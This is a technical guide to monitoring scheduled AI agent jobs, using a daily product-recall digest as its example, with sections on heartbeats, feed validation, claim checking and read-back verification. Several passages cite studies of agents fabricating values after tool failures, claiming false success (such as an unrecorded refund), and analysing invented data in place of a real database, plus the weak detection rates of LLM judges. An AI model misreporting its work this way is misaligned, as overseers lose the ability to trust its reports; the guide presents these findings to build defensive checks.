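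The service needs an expected time for the ping and a limit on how much longer to wait, which Healthchecks calls the grace time. As *Simple and Effective Cron Job Monitoring* explains, a job is "Up" until the next ping is due, "Late" during the grace time, and "Down" after that. The service sends the alert when the job changes from Late to Down.

The owner can enter the expected time as an interval or in cron notation. The recall job needs cron notation because it doesn't run at weekends. An interval of one day would cause a false alarm every Saturday.

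A job can also send a start signal. According to *Measuring Script Run Time*, the service then treats the job as failed if no success signal follows within the grace time. The start signal helps distinguish a stuck job, which has sent only that signal, from a job that never started, which has sent none.

### When to send the success signal

The simplest setup sends the ping whenever the job's command ends with exit code 0, which means it finished without an error. That is too early for an agent. The recall run ended normally with one feed missing, so this heartbeat would have reported it as healthy, as the status did.

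The wrapper should therefore send the success signal only after the output has passed its checks. If a check fails, the wrapper can report the failure immediately instead of letting the grace time run out. If every feed was readable but there was nothing to report, the run must still count as a success, because otherwise the missing signal would raise a false alarm.

Imoto now uses a wrapper with four exit codes: 0 for a finished task, 64 for a configuration error, 65 for no usable output and 78 for a run the agent skipped on purpose. The wrapper logs the code and sends it to the heartbeat service even when the agent's script crashes. The day after Imoto installed it, a third agent began returning 65, and the dashboard showed this within twenty minutes.

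The agent itself shouldn't have the ping address. If it did, the success signal would be one more claim by the agent.

### Choosing a grace time for a 06:00 job

Suppose the last 14 good runs of the recall job finished this many minutes after 06:00:

5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 7, 6, 5, 6, 6, 5, 12

In the 12-minute run, a slow feed needed several retries. The owner could consider these grace times:

| Grace time | Alert if the run never starts | Good runs that would have caused a false alarm |
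|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 06:08 | 1 of 14 |
| 15 minutes | 06:15 | 0 of 14 |
| 30 minutes | 06:30 | 0 of 14 |
| 2 hours | 08:00 | 0 of 14 |

One false alarm in 14 runs would mean about 19 a year. Fifteen minutes looks safe, but 14 runs are a small sample. Even if nothing about the job changes, the next run has roughly a 1 in 15 chance of being the slowest so far, and it could be much slower than 12 minutes.

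How long an alert can wait depends on when someone needs the output. If the staff read the digest at 08:00, an alert at 06:30 leaves 90 minutes to fix the problem and repeat the run. An alert at 06:15 would gain little, and one at 08:00 would be too late, so a 30-minute wait is reasonable.

Once a run has started, it can have a tighter limit, such as 20 minutes, because the limit no longer has to allow for a late start. Healthchecks uses the same grace time for late starts and for run time (*Configuring Checks*), so the wrapper has to enforce the shorter limit by stopping the agent and reporting a failure. Setting this limit too low is worse than a false alarm, because the wrapper would stop good runs before they finish.

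Some hosted schedulers also start jobs late. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code cloud task scheduled exactly on the hour can start several minutes late, and suggests a time such as 9:07.

Other guides recommend waiting longer. *Alerting*, from the developers of the widely used monitoring system Prometheus, says a single failed run shouldn't need a person's attention. It advises allowing enough time for at least two full runs, for example 10 hours for a job that runs every 4 hours and takes an hour. In Robust Perception's *Idempotent cron jobs are operable cron jobs*, a job that needs to succeed once a day is scheduled twice, and the second run stops immediately if the first one worked.

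Waiting a whole day would be risky for product recalls, but the retailer could add a second launch at 06:30 and move the alert to 07:00. Most temporary faults would then clear up without waking anyone, provided a second run does no harm.

### Runs that happen twice

A scheduler can crash just after sending another machine the command to start a job. Its replacement may be unable to determine whether the job started, so sending the command again could repeat the run, and not sending it could skip the run.

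Davidovič explains in *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, that Google's internal scheduler is designed to skip a run rather than risk running it twice, because owners can usually recover from a missed run but can't take back a newsletter that went out twice. The scheduler that Google Cloud offers to customers instead aims to run a job at least once for each scheduled time, and in rare cases runs it more than once.

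Google Cloud therefore tells customers to make their jobs idempotent, which means that running a job twice leaves everything as it would be after one run. The recall job is not idempotent yet, because a second run could add the same 29 rows and post another digest. The owner can fix this in three places:

- The run: the wrapper identifies each run by its scheduled time and records that identifier before starting the agent. A second launch for 06:00 on 4 December finds the entry and stops, unless the first run failed or exceeded its time limit.
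- The rows: the database refuses a second row with the same agency and notice number. These values have to come from the feed, because an agent may describe the same notice in different words each time.
- The digest: the wrapper includes the run's identifier in the message and searches the channel for it before posting.

The search covers a crash after the digest goes out but before the wrapper records it. For such cases, Davidovič requires either that the action is safe to repeat or that the system can look up whether it happened.

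For skipped runs, Robust Perception recommends that a job save a checkpoint of how far it got, so the next run can continue from there. The recall job should keep one checkpoint per feed and move it only after reading that feed successfully. On Monday it would then request everything from feed 7 since Thursday's run and collect the twelve missing notices, if the feed still listed them.

### Time zones and clock changes

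A heartbeat service can send false alarms if its schedule uses a different time zone from the job's. Suppose the retailer is in London and sets up the heartbeat in winter, when London time matches UTC. The job runs at 06:00 UTC, but the owner enters 06:00 London time in the heartbeat service. After the clocks go forward in March, the job starts at 07:00 London time, and the service sends a false alarm at 06:30 every weekday. Healthchecks names a time zone mismatch as the likely cause when pings are consistently an hour early or late.

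The same cron expression can also mean different times within one product. In Claude Code, `0 9 * * 1-5` means 09:00 UTC for a cloud task but 09:00 local time for a task on the user's own computer.

Jobs scheduled during a clock change may not run. AWS's *Schedule types in EventBridge Scheduler* describes a daily job set for 02:30 in Los Angeles. In spring the clocks jump from 01:59 to 03:00, so AWS skips that day's run. In autumn the hour from 01:00 to 02:00 repeats there, but AWS runs a daily job scheduled in that hour only once. Other schedulers may handle this differently, so the simplest solution is to schedule in UTC or avoid the early hours of the morning.

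### How hosted schedulers stop running jobs

Hosted schedulers have their own rules for skipping, pausing and holding runs. The table draws on Anthropic's guides to cloud and local tasks and OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, all from November 2026, and on the May 2026 version of OpenAI's Codex guide.

| Scheduler | Cause | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, cloud | The GitHub connection is missing or has expired | The task skips its runs. After 72 hours it turns off, and the owner has to reconnect and turn it on again |
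| Claude Code, cloud | The account has reached its usage limit and has no extra credits | The service rejects runs until the limit resets |
| Claude Code, cloud and local | An action needs approval | The run waits until someone answers |
| Claude Code, local | The computer is asleep | The task skips the run, then makes one catch-up run when the computer wakes |
| ChatGPT | The task needs approval or is inactive, or someone archived or deleted its chat | The task may pause until someone deals with it |
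| Codex, local project | The app is closed or the project is not on the disk | The task cannot run as scheduled |
| Codex | The safety settings forbid an action | By default the tool call fails without a request for approval |

The catch-up rule can lose work. If a laptop sleeps through six daily runs, Claude Code makes up only the most recent one when the laptop wakes. With a prompt for "today's notices", the job would miss the other five days. The catch-up run may also start many hours late, so Anthropic suggests adding instructions for late runs to the prompt.

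Approvals are easier to handle in advance. For local tasks, Anthropic advises running a new task once by hand and choosing "always allow" for each tool it needs. This doesn't work for tools whose developers require a person's answer on every call, so a scheduled run that uses one will stall each time.

An owner who can't put a wrapper around a hosted agent can still use a heartbeat. At 06:20, a small program running elsewhere could look for the new rows and the digest, check them and send the ping. Davidovič likewise recommends monitoring a job's effects independently of the scheduler.

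### Comparing the jobs that should exist with those that do

Heartbeat monitoring can miss a job that fails from the start. In Healthchecks, a job that has never sent a ping stays in the "New" state, so it can't become late. The owner should run each new job once and confirm that the first ping arrives.

The job that never ran in Wu's system could have fallen into this gap. It was on the list of jobs that should run, but someone had to remember to add it to cron. A check before deployment could have caught the omission, but it looked for only one of two possible warnings. The program that installed cron entries could also report success when installation had failed.

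Wu then built a program that compares the list of declared jobs with the real cron entries during every audit. It could also correct the schedule, and a bug caused the same duplicate entry to appear in cron three times. Wu's audits now only report differences.

A daily check should confirm that each declared job has exactly one scheduler entry, that the entry is switched on, and that the job's last success is recent enough. It should also list any undeclared entries, since these may be old jobs that are still changing records.

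Without a declared list, an owner may not be able to tell a job that has stopped working from one that was retired. Newlin (2026), in *Automations Don't Break. They Go Quiet. Here Is How to Notice*, reports an audit of 236 recurring jobs at Viktor, a company that sells AI agents for office work. Of these, 138 had run in the past week and another 45 in the past month. The other 53 (22%) had produced nothing for more than a month, and the staff couldn't immediately tell which ones they had retired on purpose.

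This is a vendor's account of its own workspace. The 53 included finished experiments and monitors for projects that had ended, so 22% is not a failure rate. Newlin says expired connections to other services are the most common reason that jobs go quiet, but gives no counts. A declared list would have settled many of these cases if each entry had an owner, an expected frequency and, where relevant, a retirement date.

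Newlin also suggests telling the agent to post in a separate channel whenever it can't complete a run. This can reveal an expired connection, but only if the agent starts and detects the problem.

### Keeping the alerts separate

Monitoring programs can fail silently too. In Wu's system, a watchdog script that checked other parts crashed on malformed text, and a quirk of the machine's older command shell disabled the alarm that should have reported the crash. The watchdog stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. It now updates a small file while it is working, and an independent job checks the file's age.

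After the nine-hour outage in which three alarms failed, Wu also made it a rule that an alert must not depend on the thing it reports on. If the recall job sent its alerts through the same Slack connection as its digest, one expired password could block both. The heartbeat service should send the alerts by another route, such as email or a phone call. Healthchecks recommends setting up several routes and can repeat an email every hour or every day while a job is down.

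Prometheus recommends testing the whole alert route by sending a test alert from the first monitoring component to the email inbox, which is better than checking each component separately.

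## Checking the sources and tracing the output back to them

Before the wrapper sends the recall job's success signal, it must confirm that the feeds delivered what they should and that the rows and the digest agree with the feeds. It can run some of these checks before the agent reads anything, and so before a broken feed can affect the output.

### Checking the feeds before the agent reads them

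Companies that copy data between databases every night have long dealt with deliveries that arrive on time but are old, short or malformed. Their usual solution is a set of declared rules. The owner writes down what good data looks like, and a program tests every delivery against that description. For a feed, the rules should cover four properties:

- Freshness: the newest notice is recent enough.
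- Volume: the number of notices is plausible.
- Structure: the response really is a feed, and each notice has the expected fields.
- Completeness: every feed responded and delivered everything it had.

In *Deequ* (2018), Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues described Amazon's open-source library for rules that check data. In their example, a program predicts clicks on film trailers, and one rule requires every trailer to last between 30 and 300 seconds. The rule fails if somebody switches the unit to milliseconds or replaces missing durations with zeros, and the program can then stop and notify an engineer.

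TensorFlow Data Validation, a library from Google, checks data against a schema, which lists the expected fields with their types and permitted values. The library can draft a schema from existing data, but its guide strongly advises people to review the draft. The documentation page *freshness* describes a simple way to check the age of data in dbt, a tool that builds database tables. dbt finds the newest timestamp in a table, compares it with the current time, and gives a warning or an error if the gap exceeds the owner's limits.

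Here is one rule in the style of each tool, written for the recall feeds:

| Tool | Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | `.isComplete("notice_number", "published")` | Every notice has a number and a publication date |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | `tfdv.get_feature(schema, 'brand').presence.min_fraction = 0.9` | At least 90% of notices name a brand |
| dbt | `error_after: {count: 72, period: hour}` | The newest notice is no more than 72 hours old |

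The retailer doesn't need to install all three for twelve feeds, because a few lines of code in the feed reader can apply the same rules.

If an agency publishes nothing at weekends, its newest notice at 06:00 on Monday may date from Friday afternoon, more than 60 hours earlier, so a 24-hour age limit would raise a false alarm every Monday. The 72-hour limit avoids that, but it wouldn't catch a feed that stopped updating on Monday evening until Friday's run. Not counting weekend hours would allow a shorter limit.

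The age also has to come from the notices themselves. Several of dbt's examples use the time a row was loaded, which would make a week-old copy of a feed look new if the job had fetched it this morning. A single new notice can also make a feed look fresh when most of the others are missing. One of dbt's examples handles this by ignoring any day with 2,000 rows or fewer when finding the newest data.

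Feed 7 breaks all four kinds of rule today. Its response contains no dates and no notices, it isn't in feed format, and it leaves the job with 11 of 12 feeds readable. The structure rule is the most useful here because it doesn't depend on how many notices are normal. A volume rule needs a limit, which the owner can set by hand or learn from earlier runs.

Stopping the whole job, as in the trailer example, would keep 29 genuine recalls from the staff. It makes more sense for the feed reader to set feed 7 aside and let the agent work on the other eleven, as long as the agent and the staff both know that one is missing.

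### Telling an empty feed from a broken one

A feed that yields no notices may have had nothing new, refused the request or broken down. Only the feed reader sees the original response, so it should record a different result for each case:

| What the feed reader received | Result to record | Try again? |
|---|---|---|
| A valid feed with nothing new | Empty | No |
| A refusal, such as 401 or 403 | Refused | No, someone has to restore access |
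| A timeout or server error | Failed | Once or twice |
| An error page with the status 200 | Unreadable | Once |
| A valid feed with fewer notices than its stated total | Partial | Once |

The advice on retrying follows the instructions that Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford gave a supervising model in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026).

Agents answer much more honestly when a tool reports an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for facts, such as an account balance, that it could get only from a tool set up never to return a usable value. When the tool reported an error, the model gave no dishonest answers under the study's main prompt. When the tool reported success, the model answered dishonestly in 45% of cases where a redaction mark replaced the value, 23% where the value was corrupted and 8% where the result was empty. Dishonest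 answers included inventing values, making false excuses and reading missing data as zero or "none", as the recall agent did.

Sethi and colleagues then required the model to start its answer with a line declaring the retrieval OK or FAILED. This reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. The line is easy to add, and a wrapper can read it without another model. However, every retrieval result in the experiment was unusable, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would wrongly reject a good one. The tools were also simulated, and most of the tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model.

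Such a line also depends on the agent detecting a problem. Kaynar and colleagues gave four models tasks involving real files and databases, and made the tools fail in nine ways over 2,100 runs. Partial results that looked complete did the most damage. Agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38% of those runs, compared with 15% when the operating system denied them permission. In one example, the agent received half the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The real total was $48,750. An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication overall, but not for partial results, because the agents didn't detect that anything was missing.

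*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool can't detect when its own search has failed. A query with a known answer can help. The recall job could request everything since the run before last from each feed, so the response should include some notices already in the table. If a busy feed returns none of them, it has probably stopped working or changed how it interprets the request. The overlap does no harm because the database rejects duplicate rows.

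### The backup that failed for 60 days

Mistaking a permission error for an empty result helped prolong the 60-day backup failure in Wu's system. The assistant was supposed to save backups to an external drive, but macOS kept blocking it with an error that means "operation not permitted".

Over several weeks, Wu used data to rule out six explanations, including the drive's format, file ownership and a loose connection. Wu found and repaired a fault in the file ownership, but the backup still didn't work.

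macOS was also blocking the diagnostic programs that should have listed open files, access rules and disk snapshots, and their empty output looked normal. The cause eventually turned up in the macOS log. Programs that cron starts don't have a permission called Full Disk Access by default, so macOS had blocked both the backup and the diagnostic programs for the same reason.

A test with a known answer would have exposed the problem. If a program that lists open files omits one that the tester has just opened, its empty list is not evidence that no files are open.

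### Support and coverage

After the agent finishes, the wrapper can find invented claims and copying mistakes by measuring support, the share of claims in the output that are backed by a source. It can find omissions by measuring coverage, the share of new source items that either appear in the output or have a recorded reason for their absence.

For the table of recalls, both checks can match rows to notices by agency and notice number. The wrapper checks that each new row matches a stored notice, and then that each stored notice has either a new row or a reason for not adding one. The agent can choose the reason from a short list, such as "already in the table" or "outside our product range".

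On an ordinary day the feeds might hold 44 notices. Of these, 41 become rows, 2 are already in the table and 1 is for farm machinery, which the retailer doesn't sell, so all 44 are accounted for. If the agent had added only 40 rows, the wrapper could identify the missing notice. The reasons for skipping notices are still the agent's claims, so a person should read a few of them, especially if "outside our product range" suddenly becomes more common.

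Today's run gives these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| New rows that match a notice the feed reader received | 29 of 29 |
| Notices received that became rows | 29 of 29 |
| Feeds that the reader could read | 11 of 12 |
| Notices from feed 7 | 0, compared with about 12 on a usual day |

Support is 100%. The second line also shows 100% coverage, but it counts only the notices that reached the feed reader. If feed 7 had its usual 12 notices, the true coverage is 29 of 41, or 71%. You can't find this gap by checking the rows or the digest. You have to check the count for feed 7 and the "unreadable" status that the feed reader should have given it.

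Kaynar and colleagues ran into the same limit when they added a monitor that compared each final answer with what the tools had returned. Across all nine kinds of failure, the monitor reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. With partial results, the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and a version that checked answers with code alone did not help at all. An answer calculated from half the rows is still supported by those rows, so comparing the two may not reveal that data is missing.

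The digest needs a looser coverage rule than the table, because 164 words can't describe 29 recalls. The owner could require it to give the correct total, name every recall that involves a risk of serious injury, and list any feed that the job couldn't read. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they should, accepts a partial result after a critical tool failure if the agent clearly labels what it can't verify. The wrapper itself could add this label to the recall digest, since it can already identify which feed failed.

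### Checking support automatically

An automatic check needs a stored copy of each source as it was when the agent read it. Web pages change, so a claim that was right at 06:00 may not match the live page at noon.

The copy should be the original response, because anything the job derived from it may already contain errors. The fabricated crisis in Wu's system came from a store of extracted signals that had filled with error messages, so checking the digest against that store would have been a poor test.

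Exact matching is enough for most of the table. A program converts dates and numbers to one format, then compares each field in a row with the same field in the notice. This would catch the earlier run in which the agent added 40 rows but copied several dates wrongly, which a row count would miss. The program has to compare each row with its own notice, since a wrong date may be the right date for a different recall. It can check quotations by searching the stored text for the exact words.

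Exact matching works less well on prose, where a writer might round a figure or write "a dozen". *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes claim-checking software with a number-matching rule that wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. Although a mismatch in a row is almost certainly a mistake, a mismatch in the digest is only a reason to check the sentence.

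Links can be tested by opening them, but a 403 response, which means the server refused the request, doesn't necessarily mean the link is broken. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected 53,090 links written by ten models and research agents. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links didn't work. Between 3% and 13% also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, which suggests that the models had invented them. The researchers didn't count links that returned 403 as broken, because 99.7% of those pages were live when tested in a real browser.

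In the recall job, the table writer can copy each link from the feed, so the model never writes a web address and can't invent one.

None of these methods can check whether a paraphrase is accurate. Suppose a notice warns that a heater may overheat, and the digest reports that the heater has caused fires. The date, model number and link could all be correct. Detecting the error requires a claim checker, a model that assesses whether a passage implies a claim.

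The checking program first splits the digest into single claims and finds the relevant passage for each. If a model chooses the passage, the program should confirm that those words appear in the source, which prevents the checker from making up evidence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used this safeguard.

### How often citations and claim checkers are wrong

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that a claim is right. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

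More searching lowered the share of supported claims, which fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

The true shares may be somewhat higher, because another model judged the claims and had to fail any it was uncertain about. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, though the writer may have meant it for only the last one. The tests used models from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

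Hirsch and colleagues examined three open-source multi-agent research systems, using an automatic check to compare sentences from each agent with what that agent had read. Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences, while one that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. Missing citations counted as mistakes, and the systems used different models, so the number of documents doesn't explain the whole difference. The check agreed with human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

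Both studies still suggest that agents make more mistakes when they combine more material. The recall job can account for this with little extra work by having the agent prepare the rows from one notice at a time.

Claim checkers also miss unsupported claims and flag supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson combined three commercial models into one checker and tested it on 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets. On average across the datasets, it caught 77.2% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18.1% of supported ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims, was 79.5%, about the same as the best published checker. Hobbs and Hinson sell the checker, but they fixed its design before the test and published its verdict on every claim.

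With those error rates, a digest containing 20 correct claims would get three or four false flags on average. If the errors were independent, only about 2% of fully correct digests would get no flags, so sending an alert for every flagged claim would mean an alert almost every day. The checker would be more useful for showing a reviewer which sentences to read first.

Checkers' accuracy varies too much between datasets to assume that a digest of public notices would be easier to check than these datasets. Hobbs and Hinson's checker scored 91% on its best dataset and 60% on its worst. According to *ThinknCheck* (2026), another checker, MiniCheck-7B, scored 77.4% on the same collection of datasets but 50.0% on scientific claims, which is no better than guessing. The retailer should test a checker on its old digests before relying on it.

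Checking output against its source is easier with short passages and single sentences. Hobbs and Hinson's checker was more accurate with sources under 200 words (81.0%) than with sources of 800 words or more (77.4%). On summaries of news articles, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of its three models alone caught 21. Of the claims that only the full checker got right, about half depended on checking the summary one sentence at a time.

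The owner can also reduce the checker's work by having ordinary code fill in the digest's totals, product names and links from the rows. That leaves only a few sentences for the model to write and the checker to test.

### Wrong sources and copied sources

Support shows only that the output agrees with a source. If an agency publishes the wrong batch number and the agent copies it faithfully, the row passes every test of support. Hirsch and colleagues state openly that their method treats whatever an agent received as correct. Structure rules can catch a few errors of this kind, such as a recall dated next year, but a plausible wrong number will get through.

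Agencies sometimes correct their notices, and a corrected notice may keep its old number. The database would then reject it as a duplicate, and the table would keep the error. When a notice number appears again, the job should compare the notice's text or revision date with the stored version and update the row if it has changed.

Agreement between feeds can also be misleading. If a manufacturer's notice has the wrong batch number and two agencies copy it, the retailer might receive the same error from all three. A program that counted matching sources would treat the number as well confirmed. Hobbs and Hinson designed their software to count evidence with a shared origin only once, but their benchmark supplied just one source text for each claim, so it did not test this feature. The recall job could group notices by the manufacturer's reference number and treat identical wording or a shared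 spelling mistake as a sign of copying.

Sometimes the sources disagree, for instance when one agency has corrected a batch number and another has not. *AgentAbstain* counts silently picking one version as a failure and reporting the conflict as a success. For a recall, the digest should give both batch numbers, so the staff can take both batches off the shelves while somebody asks the manufacturer which number is right.

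## Checking that the claimed work was done

An agent's output can show a row that matches its notice perfectly even though the row was never added to the table. Detecting this false success requires checking the table itself.

### How often agents claim work they have not done

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success in two public collections of agent runs. The larger comes from tau2-bench, which tests agents serving simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In a typical false success, the agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it.

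The collection contains 9,876 runs by eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. After each run, a program compared the final state of the system with the state the task should have produced, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani then searched the last message of each failed run for claims such as "has been processed" and admissions such as "I'm unable to". This method classified 616 failures as false successes, 753 as honest and 361 as unclear. Human labels matched these classifications in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

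The second collection comes from AppWorld, where agents do personal tasks such as paying a friend or ordering goods. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani could identify false claims without interpreting their wording. Only two of the four agent designs ever wrote "fail". Advani counted only the failed runs from those two designs that ended with either word, which left 1,879 runs.

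| Setting | All runs | Failed runs counted | False successes, as a share of those failures | False successes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% (48% in the paper's text) | 10% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 3,510 | 1,879 | 75.8% | 41% |

The last column, calculated from Advani's counts, is more relevant to a job owner. An airline agent made a false claim in about one run in ten, not nearly half. The AppWorld figure is much higher, partly because the agents used old models such as GPT-4o and failed often. They wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those claims (71%) were false.

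The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, so agents might make fewer false claims when someone could contradict them. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only setting where the customer can do this, it produced only 15 false successes, and fixing a customer's device differs from changing a booking in many other ways.

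The share of failures that are false successes also depends on the model. In tau2-bench, it was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often wrote out reasons an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. An owner who switches models can't assume the old rate still applies.

### Reading the result back

A read-back check asks the system itself whether a change exists. It should run outside the agent, with its own read-only login, and it has four steps:

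1. List the changes that the run should have made. The list should come from the stored notices and the recorded reasons for skipping any, not from the digest.
2. Query each change in the system where it should now exist.
3. Compare the identifiers and the values with the list.
4. Look for changes that are not on the list.

For today's recall run, the list contains 29 rows, one digest and 11 checkpoints, one for each readable feed.

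| Expected result | What the checking program looks up | Today |
|---|---|---|
| 29 new rows | Rows added to the table since 06:00 | 29, with identifiers 88412 to 88440, as in the run record |
| Correct contents | Each row's agency, notice number, product and date, against the stored notice | 29 of 29 match |
| One digest | Messages in the channel that contain this run's identifier | One, message 5531 |
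| 11 checkpoints moved | The checkpoint of every feed | 11 moved, if the feed reader marked feed 7 unreadable |
| Nothing else | Older rows that changed or disappeared | None |

The run passes because its fault is in the sources. Suppose instead the agent had read all 12 feeds and reported 41 new rows, but the table had gained only 29. The first query would show that 12 rows were missing, and comparing notice numbers would show which ones.

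Row counts aren't enough for the fourth step. If the agent adds 29 rows and overwrites an old one, the table still grows by 29. The database's change log would show the overwritten row. If there is no change log, the checking program can hash every row before the run and compare the hashes afterwards. A run that should change nothing also needs the fourth step, even though its list is empty.

The checks also have to be specific enough to detect work done on the wrong data. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees. It created its own tables with 12 made-up employees and analysed those instead. The results were in the right place and format, so a program that only looked for the finished tables would have passed the run. Comparing the number of employees analysed with the number in the original database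 would have exposed the substitution.

Coded checks of this kind can be very accurate. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software, programs that read each application's state matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks. A language model judging the same runs matched them on 95. The model often had only part of a terminal window to work from and had to guess the rest, while the programs could inspect files and settings directly. The programs' seven mismatches show that code can also be wrong, for instance if its author misunderstood the task.

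### When a read-back check gives the wrong answer

Some changes take time to appear. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a guide to its hosted agents, warns that a file may not be listed until a few seconds after the agent's session ends, and advises listing the files again after a short delay. Databases can have the same problem when programs write to one copy and read from another. The checking program could look immediately, then after ten seconds, one minute and five minutes, and report a failure only if the last attempt also fails. The recall job's 30-minute grace time allows enough time for this.

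A change can also disappear. Databases often group writes into a transaction, which takes effect only if every write succeeds. A row may receive its identifier before the transaction is final, and a later error can then cancel the whole group. The run record would then contain normal-looking identifiers for rows that don't exist. The final check should therefore wait until the agent's session has closed and use a new connection.

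Tools that return success after doing nothing are harder to notice, as the 327 junk notes in Wu's system showed. The recall job could develop a similar fault because its database refuses duplicate notices. In some databases, the instruction `ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING` skips a duplicate without an error. If the table writer counts the rows it tried to add, it could report 29 when the database added 27. An update can also succeed without matching any rows. The run record therefore takes its row count from the database's reply, and the wrapper should compare that count with the list.

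In AppWorld, Advani found that false successes often contained many calls that read data and none that changed anything. This suggests a simple first test for any job that is supposed to write data. If the trace contains no successful write, the agent cannot have done the work. Finding a write doesn't confirm that the work was done, since it may have been the wrong write.

Some actions leave nothing the owner can query to confirm that they worked. An email provider's log can show that another server accepted a message, but not that anyone read it, and a supplier may accept orders through a web form but offer no way to look them up. The owner can ask the recipient's system for a receipt or send a copy to a mailbox that a program reads. The agent can also prepare the message and leave ordinary code to send it, so the owner at least doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim that it was sent.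 If none of these works, the action should be recorded as "unconfirmed" instead of "done", so the owner knows how much of the job hasn't been verified.

### Asking another model whether the run succeeded

Every job needs its own read-back queries, and writing them takes time. A common alternative is a judge, a language model that reads the trace and decides whether the run succeeded. One prompt can serve many jobs, but the same false claim that misleads the owner may also mislead the judge.

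Advani tested five models as judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on about 300 runs from tau2-bench. Each judge worked under five conditions: reading the full trace, reading the trace without the agent's closing message, reading only the user's requests and the tool calls and results, working through a checklist, and examining the run turn by turn. The best combination, Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing.

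Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. With it, the best score was 0.63. These judges could compare the expected actions with the actual tool calls, so a lack of information doesn't explain the poor result.

Confident language partly explains why judges miss failures. Three judges rated runs for failure on a scale from 0 to 1, and they rated runs that claimed completion 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs that admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. But removing the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse without it, so the message can't be the whole cause.

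Advani asked the judges whether each AppWorld task was complete, then measured how well their answers separated false successes from honest failures. Both groups had failed, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored an AUROC of about 0.5. The judges' best score, 0.54, is therefore little evidence of whether they can detect failures.

### Simple classifiers and their limits

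Advani also trained simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled runs which words and word pairs are more common in false successes. On tau2-bench tasks not in the training data, one reached an AUROC of 0.83. A 184-million-parameter language model trained on the same runs did no better. On AppWorld, the classifier used the names of the agent's calls instead of words and reached 0.95. Like the first, it only separated false claims from admitted failures, so this result doesn't show that it can find a false success among good runs.

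For tau2-bench, Advani calculated what a reviewer would find by opening only the runs with the highest scores:

| Share of runs flagged | Classifier's recall | Classifier's precision | Best judge's recall | Best judge's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

Advani concludes that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the judge for the same amount of review. This overstates the classifier's advantage, because the figures for the two appear to come from different mixes of runs. The precision and recall at the 10% flag rate imply that about 7% of the classifier's runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could find only about 22% of the false successes.

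AUROC doesn't depend on the mix, so it allows a fairer comparison. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a judge with an AUROC of 0.64 would find about 20% of false successes at a 10% flag rate on the classifier's mix. The classifier would still be ahead by a factor of three or four, instead of more than five.

The classifier's main weakness is that it learns the vocabulary of one kind of work. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the average AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83.

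A single scheduled job can rarely supply that many examples. If the recall job failed in 1% of its 260 runs a year, collecting 50 failures would take about 19 years. A company with hundreds of similar jobs could train a classifier, but the retailer would do better to write the read-back queries.

### Newer judges, and judges that can look for themselves

The judges in Advani's study are all more than a year old, and some of the agents they judged were newer. Later studies report better results in some conditions, but none repeats Advani's test with current models.

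Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used GPT-5 to look for broken rules in customer service runs. They gave it the company's policy, the correct solution and the full transcript, and asked about specific kinds of violation. People checked 150 of its findings and confirmed 134 (89%). The researchers did not measure how many violations it missed, so a judge like this could still miss most false successes.

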